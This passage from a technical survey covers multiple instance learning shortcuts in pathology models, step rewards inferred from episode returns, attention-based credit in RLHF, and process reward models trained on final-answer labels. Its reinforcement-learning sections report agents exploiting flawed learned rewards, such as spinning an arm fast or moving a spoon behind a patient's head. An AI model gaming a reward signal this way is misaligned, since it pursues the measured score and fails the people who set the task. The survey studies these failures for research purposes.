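Here vⱼ represents instance j and cₖ is concept k. Adding an instance can't worsen a match, so poison can't lower the score. The minimum means the bag must satisfy every concept, which suits the tests that require a pair. However, the paper's pseudocode reverses the two operations and takes the minimum over instances, which would allow one harmless instance to lower the score. The formula above follows the paper's text.

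### What passing and failing mean

SIL, the support vector machine trained on copied bag labels, passed the presence test with an AUC of 0.998, although it is trained without the any-positive rule. It probably passed because such methods usually take the highest instance prediction as the bag prediction. Any model with true max pooling will pass, apart from chance variation, even if its instance scores are random. The presence test therefore measures how a model combines instances more than whether it has learned to recognize the right ones. Raff and Holt accept this limit, writing that their tests are "not certificates of correctness".

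The test is also limited to shortcuts based on the absence of an instance. The green ink in the earlier example was in the positive bags, so a max-pooling model could use it without breaking the any-positive rule. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that max pooling may learn such a cue if it is common in positive slides and absent from negative ones.

The poison is in every negative training bag and no positive one, and it looks unlike anything else in the data. Failing the test therefore shows that a model can use the absence of an instance when the cue is perfect, but it doesn't show that the model will do so with the weaker cues in real data.

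Using negative evidence may also be reasonable. Suppose the task is to tell whether a photograph contains a wolf, and a leash is visible in 40% of the photographs without a wolf but only 1% of those with one. If a model can't tell from the animal's shape whether it is a wolf or a dog, a leash should lower the probability of a wolf from 50% to about 2%. The label still follows the any-positive rule, since a leash doesn't stop an animal from being a wolf, but a model that ignored the leash would make worse predictions.

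Raff and Holt would still exclude such evidence where conditions may change or someone may try to deceive the model. Malware detection is an example, because a computer is infected if even one program on it is malicious. If harmless content lowers the score, an attacker can hide the malicious program by adding more of it. Raff and Holt say this has worked against commercial antivirus software. They also argue that a model should diagnose cancer only because it has found cancer, not because something unrelated is missing.

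Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2025), in *Synthetic Data Reveals Generalization Gaps in Correlated Multiple Instance Learning*, tested evidence from neighbouring instances, which Raff and Holt's tests leave out. Their artificial bags resemble scans made of 15 to 45 slices, each with 768 features, only one of which is informative. That feature has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0, except in three neighbouring slices of each positive bag, where the mean is 2. A single slice is often ambiguous, but averaging three neighbouring slices reduces the standard deviation to 0.58 and makes the shift much easier to see.

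Because Harvey and colleagues generated the data themselves, they could calculate the best possible prediction. For a bag of n slices with values x₁, …, xₙ of the important feature, the odds that it is positive are

odds = (1/(n − 2)) Σᵤ exp[(2xᵤ − 2) + (2xᵤ₊₁ − 2) + (2xᵤ₊₂ − 2)]

The sum runs over all n − 2 possible positions of the three shifted slices. Even with 10,000 training bags, max, mean and attention pooling had bag AUCs at least 0.04 below this optimum, and TransMIL was at least 0.03 below it. A method that smooths features between neighbours came within 0.014. Scoring each slice on its own therefore lowers bag AUC when neighbouring slices are informative. But Harvey and colleagues could set TransMIL's parameters by hand so that it nearly matched the optimum, so the network can represent a near-optimal solution that training failed to find.

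### What a failed bag test implies for instance scores

The unit tests measure only bag predictions, so they don't directly show whether instance scores are correct. Suppose a model has learned only the no-poison rule. It gives every bag log-odds of 3, or a 95% probability of being positive, and subtracts 6 from the log-odds if it detects poison. In a positive training bag, no instance contributes to the 95%, so a faithful score would be zero for every instance, giving an instance AUC of 0.5. An attention heatmap would still highlight some instances, even though the prediction depends on the absence of poison.

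In a negative bag, the poison determines the prediction and may well have the largest attention weight. Someone who reads high attention as a sign of tumour would then mistake the poison for tumour, when it is evidence against tumour.

But a model can also rank the test bags wrongly and the instances correctly. The model that added 10 for a positive instance and subtracted 15 for poison had a bag AUC of 0. If each instance's score is its own contribution, positive instances score 10, background 0 and poison −15, so the instance AUC is 1. A failed unit test is therefore a reason to distrust instance scores, but not proof that they are wrong. Synthetic bags with known key instances allow a direct check, and *milearn* (2025), a software package for MIL, can generate them.

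### The presence test on real slides

Liu and colleagues ran a version of the presence test on CAMELYON16 and also measured patch performance. In the training set, they tinted a random 20% of the patches in every normal slide green. In the test set, they tinted 20% of the patches in the tumour slides instead. Every model had a slide AUC of 1.00 on the altered training slides. The table compares the test results with those of models trained and tested on the original slides.

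| Model | Slide AUC, original | Slide AUC, green test | Patch F1, original | Patch F1, green test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 0.805 | 0.007 | 0.157 | 0.142 |
| TransMIL | 0.835 | 0.001 | – | – |
| Conjunctive pooling | 0.812 | 0.000 | 0.395 | 0.099 |
| DSMIL | 0.773 | 0.377 | 0.247 | 0.312 |
| mi-Net | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.384 | 0.384 |
| CausalMIL | 0.809 | 0.808 | 0.365 | 0.366 |
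| FocusMIL | 0.871 | 0.868 | 0.400 | 0.384 |

The results for slides closely match those on Raff and Holt's artificial bags. Attention pooling and TransMIL ranked almost every tumour slide below the normal ones, while the three max-pooling models at the bottom of the table were barely affected.

Conjunctive pooling provides the clearest evidence about instance scores. On the original slides, it was among the best models at finding tumour patches, but the green shortcut reduced its F1 by three-quarters. Jang and Kwon's theorem supports this design, but the design did not protect against the shortcut, because a weighted sum of patch predictions can still fall when a harmless patch is added to the slide.

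Slide and patch results are less closely linked in the other models. Attention pooling already identified patches poorly before the change, so its patch scores had little room to fall. DSMIL, which combines attention with a separate max-pooling classifier for patches, did somewhat better on patches in the green test, although its slide AUC was worse than chance. Its results varied widely between runs, but Liu and colleagues attribute its relatively good patch scores to the separate classifier.

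### When max pooling is enough

Liu and colleagues also try to prove that max pooling leads a model to rely only on tumour. They mainly assume that every staining or scanning effect and every type of healthy tissue found in tumour slides also occurs in some normal slides. A model that gave a high score to anything other than tumour would then also give some normal slide a high score and be penalized in training. This assumption is close to Doran and Ray's requirement that every kind of negative instance sometimes appears in a negative bag.

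The proof assumes that the best model has a training loss of exactly zero, which a network that outputs probabilities never reaches. In practice, using a cue that is rare in normal slides may add little to the loss, so the proof offers only limited reassurance about real models.

Max pooling can also fail without any shortcut. Liu and colleagues trained models on CAMELYON17 slides from three hospitals and tested them on 200 slides from two others. Attention pooling had a slide AUC of 0.788 and conjunctive pooling 0.832, but mi-Net and CausalMIL, the two networks that Raff and Holt recommend as a starting point, scored only 0.507 and 0.510, hardly better than chance. Liu and colleagues found that such models can memorize individual patches from the training slides instead of learning what tumour looks like.

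FocusMIL, the paper's own model, keeps max pooling but limits how much detail it retains about each patch and trains on several slides at a time. Its AUC on the new hospitals was 0.872. Since mi-Net also uses max pooling, FocusMIL's advantage over it comes from these two changes rather than from following the any-positive rule more strictly.

### Shortcuts in unaltered data

The green patches were artificial, and evidence from unaltered data is less precise. Chen, Sun and Zhao warn in *CaMIL* that slide-trained models can learn misleading associations, for example by relying on colour alone. *Interventional Multi-Instance Learning with Deconfounded Instance-Level Prediction* describes models that give similar scores to all instances in a bag because they respond to the shared context as well as the key instance. The experiments described earlier, which added or removed tissue, showed directly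 that some attention models respond to regions without tumour. None of these findings isolates a natural shortcut that depends on the absence of an instance, so it is unknown how often models use one outside the synthetic tests.

Ordinary benchmarks are unlikely to reveal that a model breaks the any-positive rule. Dhrubo and colleagues compared their rule-following network with DSMIL on six collections of medical images, and DSMIL had the higher bag AUC on four of them. They think models like DSMIL can "cheat", but the higher AUC could come from a shortcut or from legitimate context. Both would raise the score if the test images come from the same source as the training images.

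Raff and Holt's tests are easy to run because *torchmil* (Castro-Macías, Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025), a software library for MIL, includes them as ready-made datasets. But the paper's evaluation of the library's 14 models reports only slide-level results on CAMELYON16, where TransMIL is among the best, with an AUC of 0.977.

Breaking the any-positive rule does not always make a model bad at finding tumour. Averaging patch predictions breaks the rule, because adding a healthy patch lowers the average, but Keshvarikhojasteh and colleagues found that it ranked tumour patches in CAMELYON16 better than both max and attention pooling.

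## Step rewards inferred from episode returns

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For many tasks, people can judge how well a whole episode went but not how good each step was. A model trained on these judgements can still estimate a reward for every step. People use these estimates to train new agents and to find which step made an episode succeed or fail. Estimates that work well for training can still be useless for finding mistakes.

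### A sum in place of the any-positive rule

Step t of an episode consists of a state sₜ and an action aₜ, and it has a hidden reward rₜ. The return, which serves as the bag label, is the sum over all T steps:

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

The model predicts a reward for each step, and training minimizes the squared difference between the episode return G and the sum of the predictions. Early and colleagues also let a reward depend on earlier steps, so the order of the steps matters. For example, a treasure may give a reward only if the agent has already picked up a key.

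Some findings about MIL depend on the any-positive rule, under which a model can miss most positive instances and still label the bag correctly. Under the sum rule, a model that misses nine of ten equal rewards predicts a return 90% too low, so it is harder to fit returns by detecting only the few most obvious rewards. However, a return of zero gives less information about individual steps than a negative bag label does, since one step may have earned 5 points and another lost 5. A return of zero implies that every step's reward was zero only if rewards are never negative. Raff and Holt's tests also don't apply here, because a harmful step should lower the predicted return.

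Other findings don't depend on the rule that combines instance labels into a bag label. Errors can cancel in a sum as they can in a proportion. Steps that always occur together are as hard to tell apart as the spoon and the fork. A model that pools features before predicting is not directly trained to score single steps.

### Different step rewards with the same returns

Suppose an agent collects a key, walks to a chest and opens it. Only opening the chest earns anything, 10 points. To construct a different set of step rewards, give each state an arbitrary number Φ, called its potential. Then add to each step's reward the potential of the state it leads to, and subtract the potential of the state it leaves:

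r′ₜ = rₜ + Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

| Step | Potential before | Potential after | True reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the key | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Walk to the chest | 7 | −2 | 0 | −9 |
| Open the chest | −2 | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| Total | | | 10 | 10 |

The potentials in the middle of the episode cancel because each is added once and subtracted once, leaving only Φ(end) − Φ(start). If all episodes start and end with a potential of zero, the altered rewards leave every return unchanged. No number of episode returns could then show which rewards are the true ones. But anyone who used the altered rewards to look for mistakes would blame the walk to the chest.

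Training an agent on the altered rewards does no harm. Suppose an agent holding the key can either go on to the chest or give up, which ends the episode. Under the true rewards, going on earns 10 and giving up earns 0. Under the altered rewards, going on earns −9 + 12 = 3, and giving up earns −7, because the potential falls from 7 to 0. Going on is better by 10 under both sets of rewards.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this kind of change, called potential-based shaping, never alters which policy (way of choosing actions) is best. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other change may alter it, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number. Wiewiora adds in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect on learning as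 starting from different estimates of how good each action is. Shaping can therefore speed up or slow down training.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* how much returns can reveal at best when rewards depend only on the current step. A learner that knew the exact return of every possible episode could determine the rewards only up to potential-based shaping, and could not determine the rewards of steps that no episode can contain. Neither ambiguity affects the best policy in the same environment.

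Real data contain only some of the possible episodes, which makes harmful errors possible. Suppose that in every recorded episode, an agent that collects the key also opens the chest. A model could then give all 10 points to collecting the key and none to opening the chest. Shaping would subtract 10 points for giving up with the key, but no recorded episode includes that step, so the model might well predict 0 for it. An agent trained on these rewards could collect the key, give up and receive the full 10 points.

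Labels for parts of episodes would help identify step rewards. Skalse and colleagues show that if people compare fragments of any length, including single steps, the rewards of possible steps are no longer ambiguous. Comparing single steps is like labelling bags of one instance. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a known pattern of human error, so real data can only approach it.

Evaluation on whole episodes, like training on them, can miss errors in the step rewards. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward function ranks episodes in the order a person would. Potential-based shaping leaves the measure unchanged if all episodes start in the same state. This is useful for training an agent, but a reward function could have a perfect score and still give −9 for walking to the chest.

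Several methods choose one of the many possible splits and guarantee that it has the right total. *Turns Matter* (2026), which trains models to respond to live video, credits each turn with the change in the episode's score when the model acts on that turn instead of staying silent, if it then stays silent for the rest of the episode. These changes add up exactly to the difference between the final score and the score of a completely silent episode. *EBaReT* (2025), a method for bidding on online advertising, divides the total reward of a group of steps among them in proportion to the output of a separate network. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) learns how to divide a sentence's reward among its words without labels for single words. Since these methods guarantee the right total, a correct total is not evidence that the split is correct.

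The simplest choice is to spread the return evenly. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) proves that this amounts to penalizing variance among the step rewards. In the chest example, the lowest-variance split gives each step 3.33 points. Penalizing variance selects a single split, but not necessarily the correct one.

*RUDDER* (2018) credits a step with the change it causes in the predicted return, unlike methods that aim to recover the reward the environment gave at each step. Collecting the key should earn credit under this definition because it raises the agent's expected return, even though the true reward for that step is 0.

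### What the evidence on bags predicts

If step rewards behave like other instance scores, the evidence from slides, photographs and synthetic bags leads to five predictions:

1. A good fit to returns will not show that the step rewards are correct.
2. The way a model combines steps will affect its step rewards more than its fit to returns does.
3. Models that differ only in their random starting point will disagree about the same steps.
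4. Models will use cues that predict a high return without causing it.
5. An agent trained on the step rewards will find their errors and exploit them.

The last prediction has no counterpart in pathology. A slide doesn't change in response to its score, so a rare error affects few slides. An agent, however, is trained to increase its reward. If the model wrongly gives a high reward to a step that almost never occurs in its training data, the agent may learn to repeat that step as often as possible.

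### Five tasks with known step rewards

Early and colleagues tested reward models on simulated tasks where they knew the true reward of every step. In the first four, an agent moves around a square for 100 steps, and rewards come from a treasure zone:

- In Timer, each step in the zone costs 1 point until step 50 and earns 1 point afterwards.
- In Moving, the zone slides from side to side.
- In Key, the zone pays only after the agent has collected a key elsewhere.
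- In Charger, the zone pays more the longer the agent has spent in a charging area.

The fifth task, Lunar Lander, is to land a spacecraft, stay on the pad for 50 steps, then take off and hover. In the first four tasks, the models received only the agent's position and action, so they had to retain information from earlier steps to predict the rewards. For each of these tasks, the researchers selected 5,000 episodes of random actions to include a wide variety of outcomes.

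Two of the models show the effect of pooling. Both use an LSTM, a network that reads the steps in order and keeps a running memory. The first, an embedding model, predicts the return from the memory at the end of the episode. To get step rewards, Early and colleagues ran its predictor on the memory after every step and took the differences between successive predictions. The second, an instance model, predicts a reward at each step and adds up the predictions. The table gives mean squared errors on test episodes. The scales differ between tasks, so only numbers for the same task and the same kind of error are comparable.

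| Task | Return error, embedding model | Return error, instance model | Step-reward error, embedding model | Step-reward error, instance model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | 3.15 | 7.31 | 101.8 | 0.263 |
| Moving | 13.04 | 11.13 | 3.03 | 0.069 |
| Key | 0.360 | 0.488 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| Charger | 0.689 | 0.628 | 0.037 | 0.005 |
| Lunar Lander | 0.416 | 1.223 | 0.0012 | 0.00009 |

The embedding model predicted returns better than the instance model on three of the five tasks, but predicted step rewards worse on all five. On Key and Lunar Lander, it had the lowest return error of all four models. On Timer, its squared error on step rewards was 102, so a typical prediction was off by about 10, although the true rewards are only −1, 0 or 1. Predicting 0 for every step would have given a squared error of at most 1.

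The differences between successive predictions add up to the predicted return, so the large errors on single steps must have cancelled out. Early and colleagues suggest that the embedding model does badly because it never computes rewards during training. It learns to turn the memory into a return only at the end of an episode, and training doesn't constrain its predictions before then.

On the Key task, a model without memory, which scores each position on its own, had a return error of 7.76, about 20 times that of the embedding model. But its step-reward error was almost the same, at 0.011 compared with 0.010.

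The Timer results also support the prediction about retraining. Early and colleagues trained each model ten times. The embedding model's average was 102, with a standard error of 60. This implies a standard deviation of about 190 between runs, so a few very bad runs probably account for much of the average. The instance model was far more consistent, with a standard error of 0.04.

A high return error could still indicate poor step rewards. On Lunar Lander, some training runs became stuck at a return error of about 2.1, and these runs also predicted step rewards less accurately. The true rewards in this task are never negative, but the stuck models predicted many negative ones and compensated with positive ones that were too high. Discouraging negative predictions improved all the models with memory, but this required knowing something about the true rewards in advance. The Lunar Lander row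 also covers only the five of ten runs with the lowest step-reward errors, which can't be identified without the true rewards.

The best model overall was an instance model whose reward predictor also receives the current step's features directly, so the memory has to store only the past. Even this model learned a shortcut on the Key task, despite an average step-reward error of only 0.001. When Early and colleagues left an agent in the treasure zone without the key, the model eventually began to predict rewards as if the agent had it. They suspect that hardly any training episodes contained a long stay in the zone without the key, so the model learned to treat a long stay as a sign of having it.

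They then trained agents on the learned rewards and scored them by the true ones. Agents trained with the best model came closest to the performance of those trained on the true rewards, and did better than them on Timer and Lunar Lander. The learned reward for Lunar Lander was wrong in ways that may have helped. It was higher in the upper half of the hovering zone, where the craft is less likely to drop out by accident, while the true reward is the same throughout the zone. It also gave some reward on the way up from the pad.

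This is good evidence that incorrect step rewards can be useful for training, but the rewards may not be the only reason the training worked. The agents also received the model's memory as an extra input, which Early and colleagues think may have been easier to use than the true hidden information. A good fit to returns also did not ensure a good agent. On Lunar Lander, the embedding model had the lowest return error, but agents trained on its rewards almost never learned to hover.

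### When an agent exploits the learned reward

People often find it easier to say which of two episodes is better than to put a number on either. The usual model of such preferences turns the returns G_A and G_B into a probability:

P(B is preferred to A) = exp(G_B) / [exp(G_A) + exp(G_B)]

Training adjusts the step rewards until the predicted choice probabilities match the recorded choices. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the returns being compared, so comparisons give slightly less information than exact returns do.

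In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested whether rewards learned in this way lead to good behaviour. They used three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target with an arm, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. They added random actions to an expert policy to produce episodes of varying quality, then used the true reward to label the better episode in each pair. They trained a network to learn a reward function from 52,326 of these comparisons, and then trained an agent on that function for a million steps.

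| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success of agents trained on the learned reward | Success of agents trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The agents failed because the learned reward function gave higher reward to the wrong behaviour, not because they were bad at maximizing it. In the reaching task, they scored 45.0 on the learned reward, while agents trained on the true reward scored 3.4. This also rules out potential-based shaping as the explanation, since shaping would have left the best policy unchanged.

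The feeding task shows how such an error arises. In most training episodes, the spoon approaches the mouth from the front, so moving it further back brings it closer to the mouth. The model learned to reward this direction of movement instead of closeness to the mouth. This made little difference to the comparisons, but the agent learned to earn even more reward by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

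In the reaching task, high angular velocity correlated slightly with reward in the training data, and the agent exploited this by folding its arm and spinning very fast. Removing inputs that have no effect on the true reward, such as joint angles and velocities, greatly improved the results. It didn't help in the feeding task, because there the model misused an input it needed, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth.

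*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) compares such failures with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right during training, so an agent can learn to run to the right instead of getting the coin. This is the same problem as with the spoon and the fork, except that the agent's own behaviour can separate two things that always went together in the training data.

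Missing information can also cause a model to learn the wrong reward. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the feeding model, the success rate fell from 97% to 4%. The robot still brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent that also couldn't see the food but was trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, so the missing information interfered with learning the reward, not with performing the task.

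Accuracy on comparisons was also a poor guide for choosing a reward function. In experiments with simulated human errors, some models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse agents than others with 98.5%. Tien and colleagues also measured the distance between the learned and true reward functions with EPIC, a measure that ignores potential-based shaping. Functions learned from noisy comparisons were closer to the truth on the training data than those learned from clean ones, but further from it on the states that the trained agents visited. Even a check against true step rewards can therefore give the wrong answer if it uses only the original episodes.

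Tien and colleagues tried to remedy the problem by penalizing the agent for departing from the training data, but performance became even worse because the agent found ways to exploit the penalty too. In the scratching task, giving the reward model an extra input that indicated whether the robot had just made a proper scratching motion worked better. This signal could have been computed from the model's existing inputs, but the model had not learned to do so even with more data or a larger network.

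These results show that a reward function can predict preferences very well and still produce terrible behaviour. They don't show how often this happens, because Tien and colleagues chose tasks in which the problem occurs. Early and colleagues trained agents on learned rewards without running into this problem, though their tasks were simpler and they deliberately included a wide range of outcomes in their four navigation datasets.

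### Attention weights as credit for steps

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model's response is an episode and each token (a word or part of a word) is a step. A separate reward model, trained on human preferences, gives the complete response a single score. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides this score among the tokens using the reward model's attention weights, averaged over the attention heads of its last layer. If a response scores 8 and a token has a weight of 0.25, the token receives 2 points. The weights sum to one, so the tokens' rewards add up to 8.

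Attention weights are often a poor guide to what a model uses on ordinary bags, so there is reason to doubt that they identify the tokens behind the score. Chan and colleagues acknowledge one of the problems, which is that the weights are all positive, so the good and bad parts of a response get rewards with the same sign.

They offer a proof that the method is a form of potential-based shaping and therefore can't change the best policy. But any weights that sum to one, even random ones, would keep the total the same, so the argument isn't evidence for attention in particular. The proof also has a gap, because a potential may depend only on the text so far, while the attention weights and the score depend on the finished response.

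Suppose, for example, the last token of a response can be either good, which gives the response a score of 10, or mediocre, which gives it 6. If the attention weight on that token is 0.1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, the good token receives a reward of 1 and the mediocre one a reward of 3. Standard training algorithms credit a token only with rewards from that point onwards. If the attention shares are the only reward, these algorithms would favour the mediocre token, even though it leads to a worse response.

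Chan and colleagues compared their method with giving the whole reward at the end of the episode and with spreading it evenly across its steps. The table shows the average reward during training.

| Task | Reward at the end | Spread evenly | Divided by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

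In dialogue, spreading the reward evenly brought 0.66 of the 0.77-point gain, so most of the benefit came from giving rewards more often, not from identifying which tokens contributed to the score. The film reviews are better evidence for attention, which clearly beat the even split there. Still, these experiments measure how well training went, not whether the tokens with large weights were responsible for the score, and the Lunar Lander agents showed that a division of rewards can help training without being correct.

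Later work is divided on whether to use attention in this way. *SCAR* (2025) calls attention weights a "heuristic proxy for importance" and uses Shapley values for pieces of text instead. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) traces how information flows through a language model's attention and gives more credit to the tokens that carry most of it. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) takes its weights from a model that predicts future states. It warns that a step can be important for such predictions without having a high reward, so it uses the weights only to guide how the reward model divides a return.

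Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, built attention into the reward model. The model predicts a reward and an importance weight for every step of an episode segment, and scores the segment by the weighted sum of the rewards, which is a form of conjunctive pooling. On four maze tasks, agents trained with this model averaged 49, compared with 59 for agents trained on the true reward and 20 for those trained with a standard preference model.

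Kim and colleagues' evidence that the weights identify critical moments comes from plots of two maze segments. The weights rose sharply when the simulated robot turned towards the goal in one segment and when it flipped over in the other. The early evidence for attention heatmaps in pathology also relied on a few convincing pictures.

Kim and colleagues train the agents on the predicted rewards alone, without the weights. But as with attention weights on slides, the labels constrain only the product of weight and reward. A predicted reward can therefore be five times too high if its weight is five times too low, and the agent would pursue the inflated reward. Some of their experiments used artificial preferences based on the true step rewards, so they could have compared the predicted rewards with the true ones directly, but for these experiments they report only how well the trained agents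 performed.

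## Finding the first wrong reasoning step from final-answer labels

When a language model writes out a solution to a maths problem, a program can easily check the final answer against an answer key, but a person has to read the solution line by line to find where it went wrong. Developers would therefore like to train a step scorer, usually called a process reward model, on final-answer labels alone. They use step scorers to choose among several solutions to the same problem, to steer a search towards promising solutions and to supply rewards in reinforcement learning.

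### When a chain of reasoning follows the any-positive rule

One problem asks in how many ways 6 German, 5 French and 3 Italian delegates can sit in a row if each country's delegates stay together. Here is a wrong solution in four steps, with the error probabilities that a scorer trained by Jia and colleagues gave it:

| Step | Content | Does the prefix contain an error? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
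| 1 | The three groups can stand in 3! = 6 orders | no | 0.14 |
| 2 | The members can stand in 720, 120 and 6 orders | no | 0.07 |
| 3 | 6 × 720 × 120 × 6 = 3,104,400 | yes | 0.99 |
| 4 | The answer is 3,104,400 | yes | 0.99 |

The correct product is 3,110,400. Step 4 only copies the number from step 3, so it is unclear whether step 4 is also wrong. Jia and colleagues avoid this question by labelling prefixes instead of steps. A prefix is positive if it contains an error, so the first positive prefix ends at the first wrong step. The any-positive rule then holds as long as a right answer requires every step to be right.

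The order of the steps also reduces the number of possible labellings. Once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix does too. A wrong chain of four steps therefore has four possible labellings, one for each possible position of the first error, compared with 15 for four unordered instances in a positive bag.

The training label depends only on the final answer, and wrong reasoning can still lead to a right answer. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4. A model may also make an error in step 3, correct it in step 5 and finish with the right answer. In both cases, a bag labelled negative contains a positive instance, the wrong step.

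Errors are more harmful in negative bags, here the chains labelled correct, because a model learns from those bags what to ignore. A kind of mistake that rarely changes the answer will appear mostly in these chains, so a scorer can learn to ignore it.

To handle self-correction, Jia and colleagues suggest deleting whatever the model has retracted and scoring the argument that remains, but they do not test this.

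### Max pooling and the last step

Jia and colleagues first tried max pooling, the most direct version of the any-positive rule. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, on Math-Shepherd, a collection of 445,000 solutions, using only the correctness of the final answers as labels. When they averaged the scores at each relative position in 1,024 wrong solutions, the averages stayed near zero until the last step, where they rose sharply. During training, the scorer's ability to locate errors improved and then collapsed.

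The cause is that the prefixes overlap. The last prefix is the entire chain, so its label is always the bag label, and a model that scores it correctly can ignore all the others. The last prefix also contains the final answer, which the label is based on. Suppose a chain has four steps and the first error is in step 3. With max pooling, scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1 fit the bag label as well as the correct scores of 0, 0, 1 and 1.

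This is an extreme case of a model that predicts bag labels correctly but scores instances incorrectly. The collapsed scorer also follows the any-positive rule perfectly, so Raff and Holt's presence test would not detect the problem. Jia and colleagues warn that attention pooling can fail in the same way, by putting all its weight on the last prefix.

### Softmax-weighted-sum pooling

Their remedy is to give every prefix some influence on the bag prediction, with more for those that have high scores. If pₜ is the predicted probability that prefix t contains an error, the bag prediction is

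p̂ = Σ wₜpₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

As the temperature α approaches zero, the formula approaches max pooling, and as α grows, it approaches the plain mean. Unlike attention weights, these weights come directly from the predictions, so a prefix with a lower score can't get a higher weight than one with a higher score.

The next table applies the formula to the delegates' solution, using a score of 0.95 for each prefix the model flags and 0.05 for the rest.

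| Prefixes flagged | Max pooling | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the last | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| The last two (correct) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| All four | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The chain is wrong, so training favours a high bag prediction. Under max pooling, all three rows fit equally well. At a temperature of 1, flagging only the last prefix incurs a large penalty, and flagging all four gives the best fit, even though the first two are correct. Only correct solutions that begin with the same two steps can discourage the model from flagging those two prefixes.

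How strongly they do so depends on the temperature. Suppose some right four-step solutions start with the same two steps, and their other two prefixes score 0.05. At a temperature of 1, flagging the two correct prefixes lowers the overall loss if they lead to wrong answers more than 3.5 times as often as to right ones. At 0.2, this ratio would have to exceed about 260. On hard problems, a model may well fail four times out of five after starting correctly, so a high temperature could lead a scorer to flag correct steps because the problem is hard.

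### What the theorem guarantees

Jia and colleagues prove that if the temperature is low enough, a scorer minimizes the expected bag loss only if it gives the true label to every instance that can occur. They also prove that as a scorer's loss approaches this minimum, its instance scores approach the true labels. Max pooling has no such guarantee, because the collapsed scorer and the correct one have the same loss.

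Besides the any-positive rule, the theorem assumes that there is a number M such that, for any set of negative instances, positive bags containing a member of the set are at most M times as common as negative bags containing one. This is essentially Doran and Ray's condition that negative instances must sometimes appear in negative bags, with γ = 1/(1 + M). The assumption can fail for reasoning chains because, if a model never solves a certain problem, even a correct first step appears only in wrong chains, and no M is large enough.

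The theorem also describes a procedure different from the one used in training. The proof requires a temperature below 0.5, and below about 0.24 if chains can have ten steps. The limit is lower still if correct prefixes are much more common in wrong chains than in right ones. The main experiments used a temperature of 1, which Jia and colleagues chose with the help of step labels from part of the test benchmark.

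The training updates depart from the theorem too. In the exact gradient, a prefix's influence on the bag prediction is proportional to

wₜ(α + pₜ − p̂)

This is negative for any prefix that scores more than α below the bag prediction. In the first row of the table at α = 0.2, the bag prediction is 0.92 and step 3 scores 0.05, so training on this wrong solution would push that score even lower. Training can therefore reinforce early mistakes in assigning blame. Jia and colleagues avoid this by treating the weights as fixed numbers in each update, which makes every prefix's influence equal to its weight. This raised their results in one test from 62.5 to 64.3. But the updates no longer follow the slope of the loss in the theorem, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that training is not guaranteed to minimize that loss.

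### Results with final-answer labels

ProcessBench is a benchmark of about 3,400 solutions to math problems in which people have marked the first error, if there is one. One of its four parts has school problems (GSM8K), one has competition problems (MATH), and two have olympiad-level problems. A scorer must identify the first wrong step or judge the solution error-free. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the scorer's accuracy on wrong solutions and its accuracy on error-free ones, so a scorer that never flags an error gets zero.

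Jia and colleagues call their method learnable credit assignment (LCA). The 7B model had an average F1 of 40.2 when trained on Math-Shepherd's final-answer labels.

| Part of ProcessBench | First error located | Error-free solutions passed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 51% | 92% | 65.7 |
| MATH | 33% | 91% | 48.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 15% | 86% | 26.2 |
| Omni-MATH | 11% | 85% | 19.9 |

The scorer raised few false alarms but missed most errors, as expected of a model trained under the any-positive rule. On the hardest problems, it located only one error in nine.

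LCA's average was still higher than those of five other methods trained from the same pretrained model. Three of them, MathShepherd, SCAN and OmegaPRM, generate new continuations from individual steps and record how often they reach the right answer. This measures whether a solution can still succeed, not whether the steps so far are correct. PQM learns to rank a solution's steps using an estimate of where the first error is. ImplicitPRM learns from final answers alone and expresses a solution's score as a sum over its steps. PQM came second, with an average of 38.1. LCA's lead came from the two easier sets, which are also the source of the training problems. PQM did better than LCA on both harder sets, and ImplicitPRM also did better than LCA on Omni-MATH.

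Training taught the model something about errors, since the untrained backbone scored only 19.9 when prompted to find them. With a smaller 3-billion-parameter backbone, LCA scored 37.6 and the next best method scored 30.9.

### Cleaner labels and lucky answers

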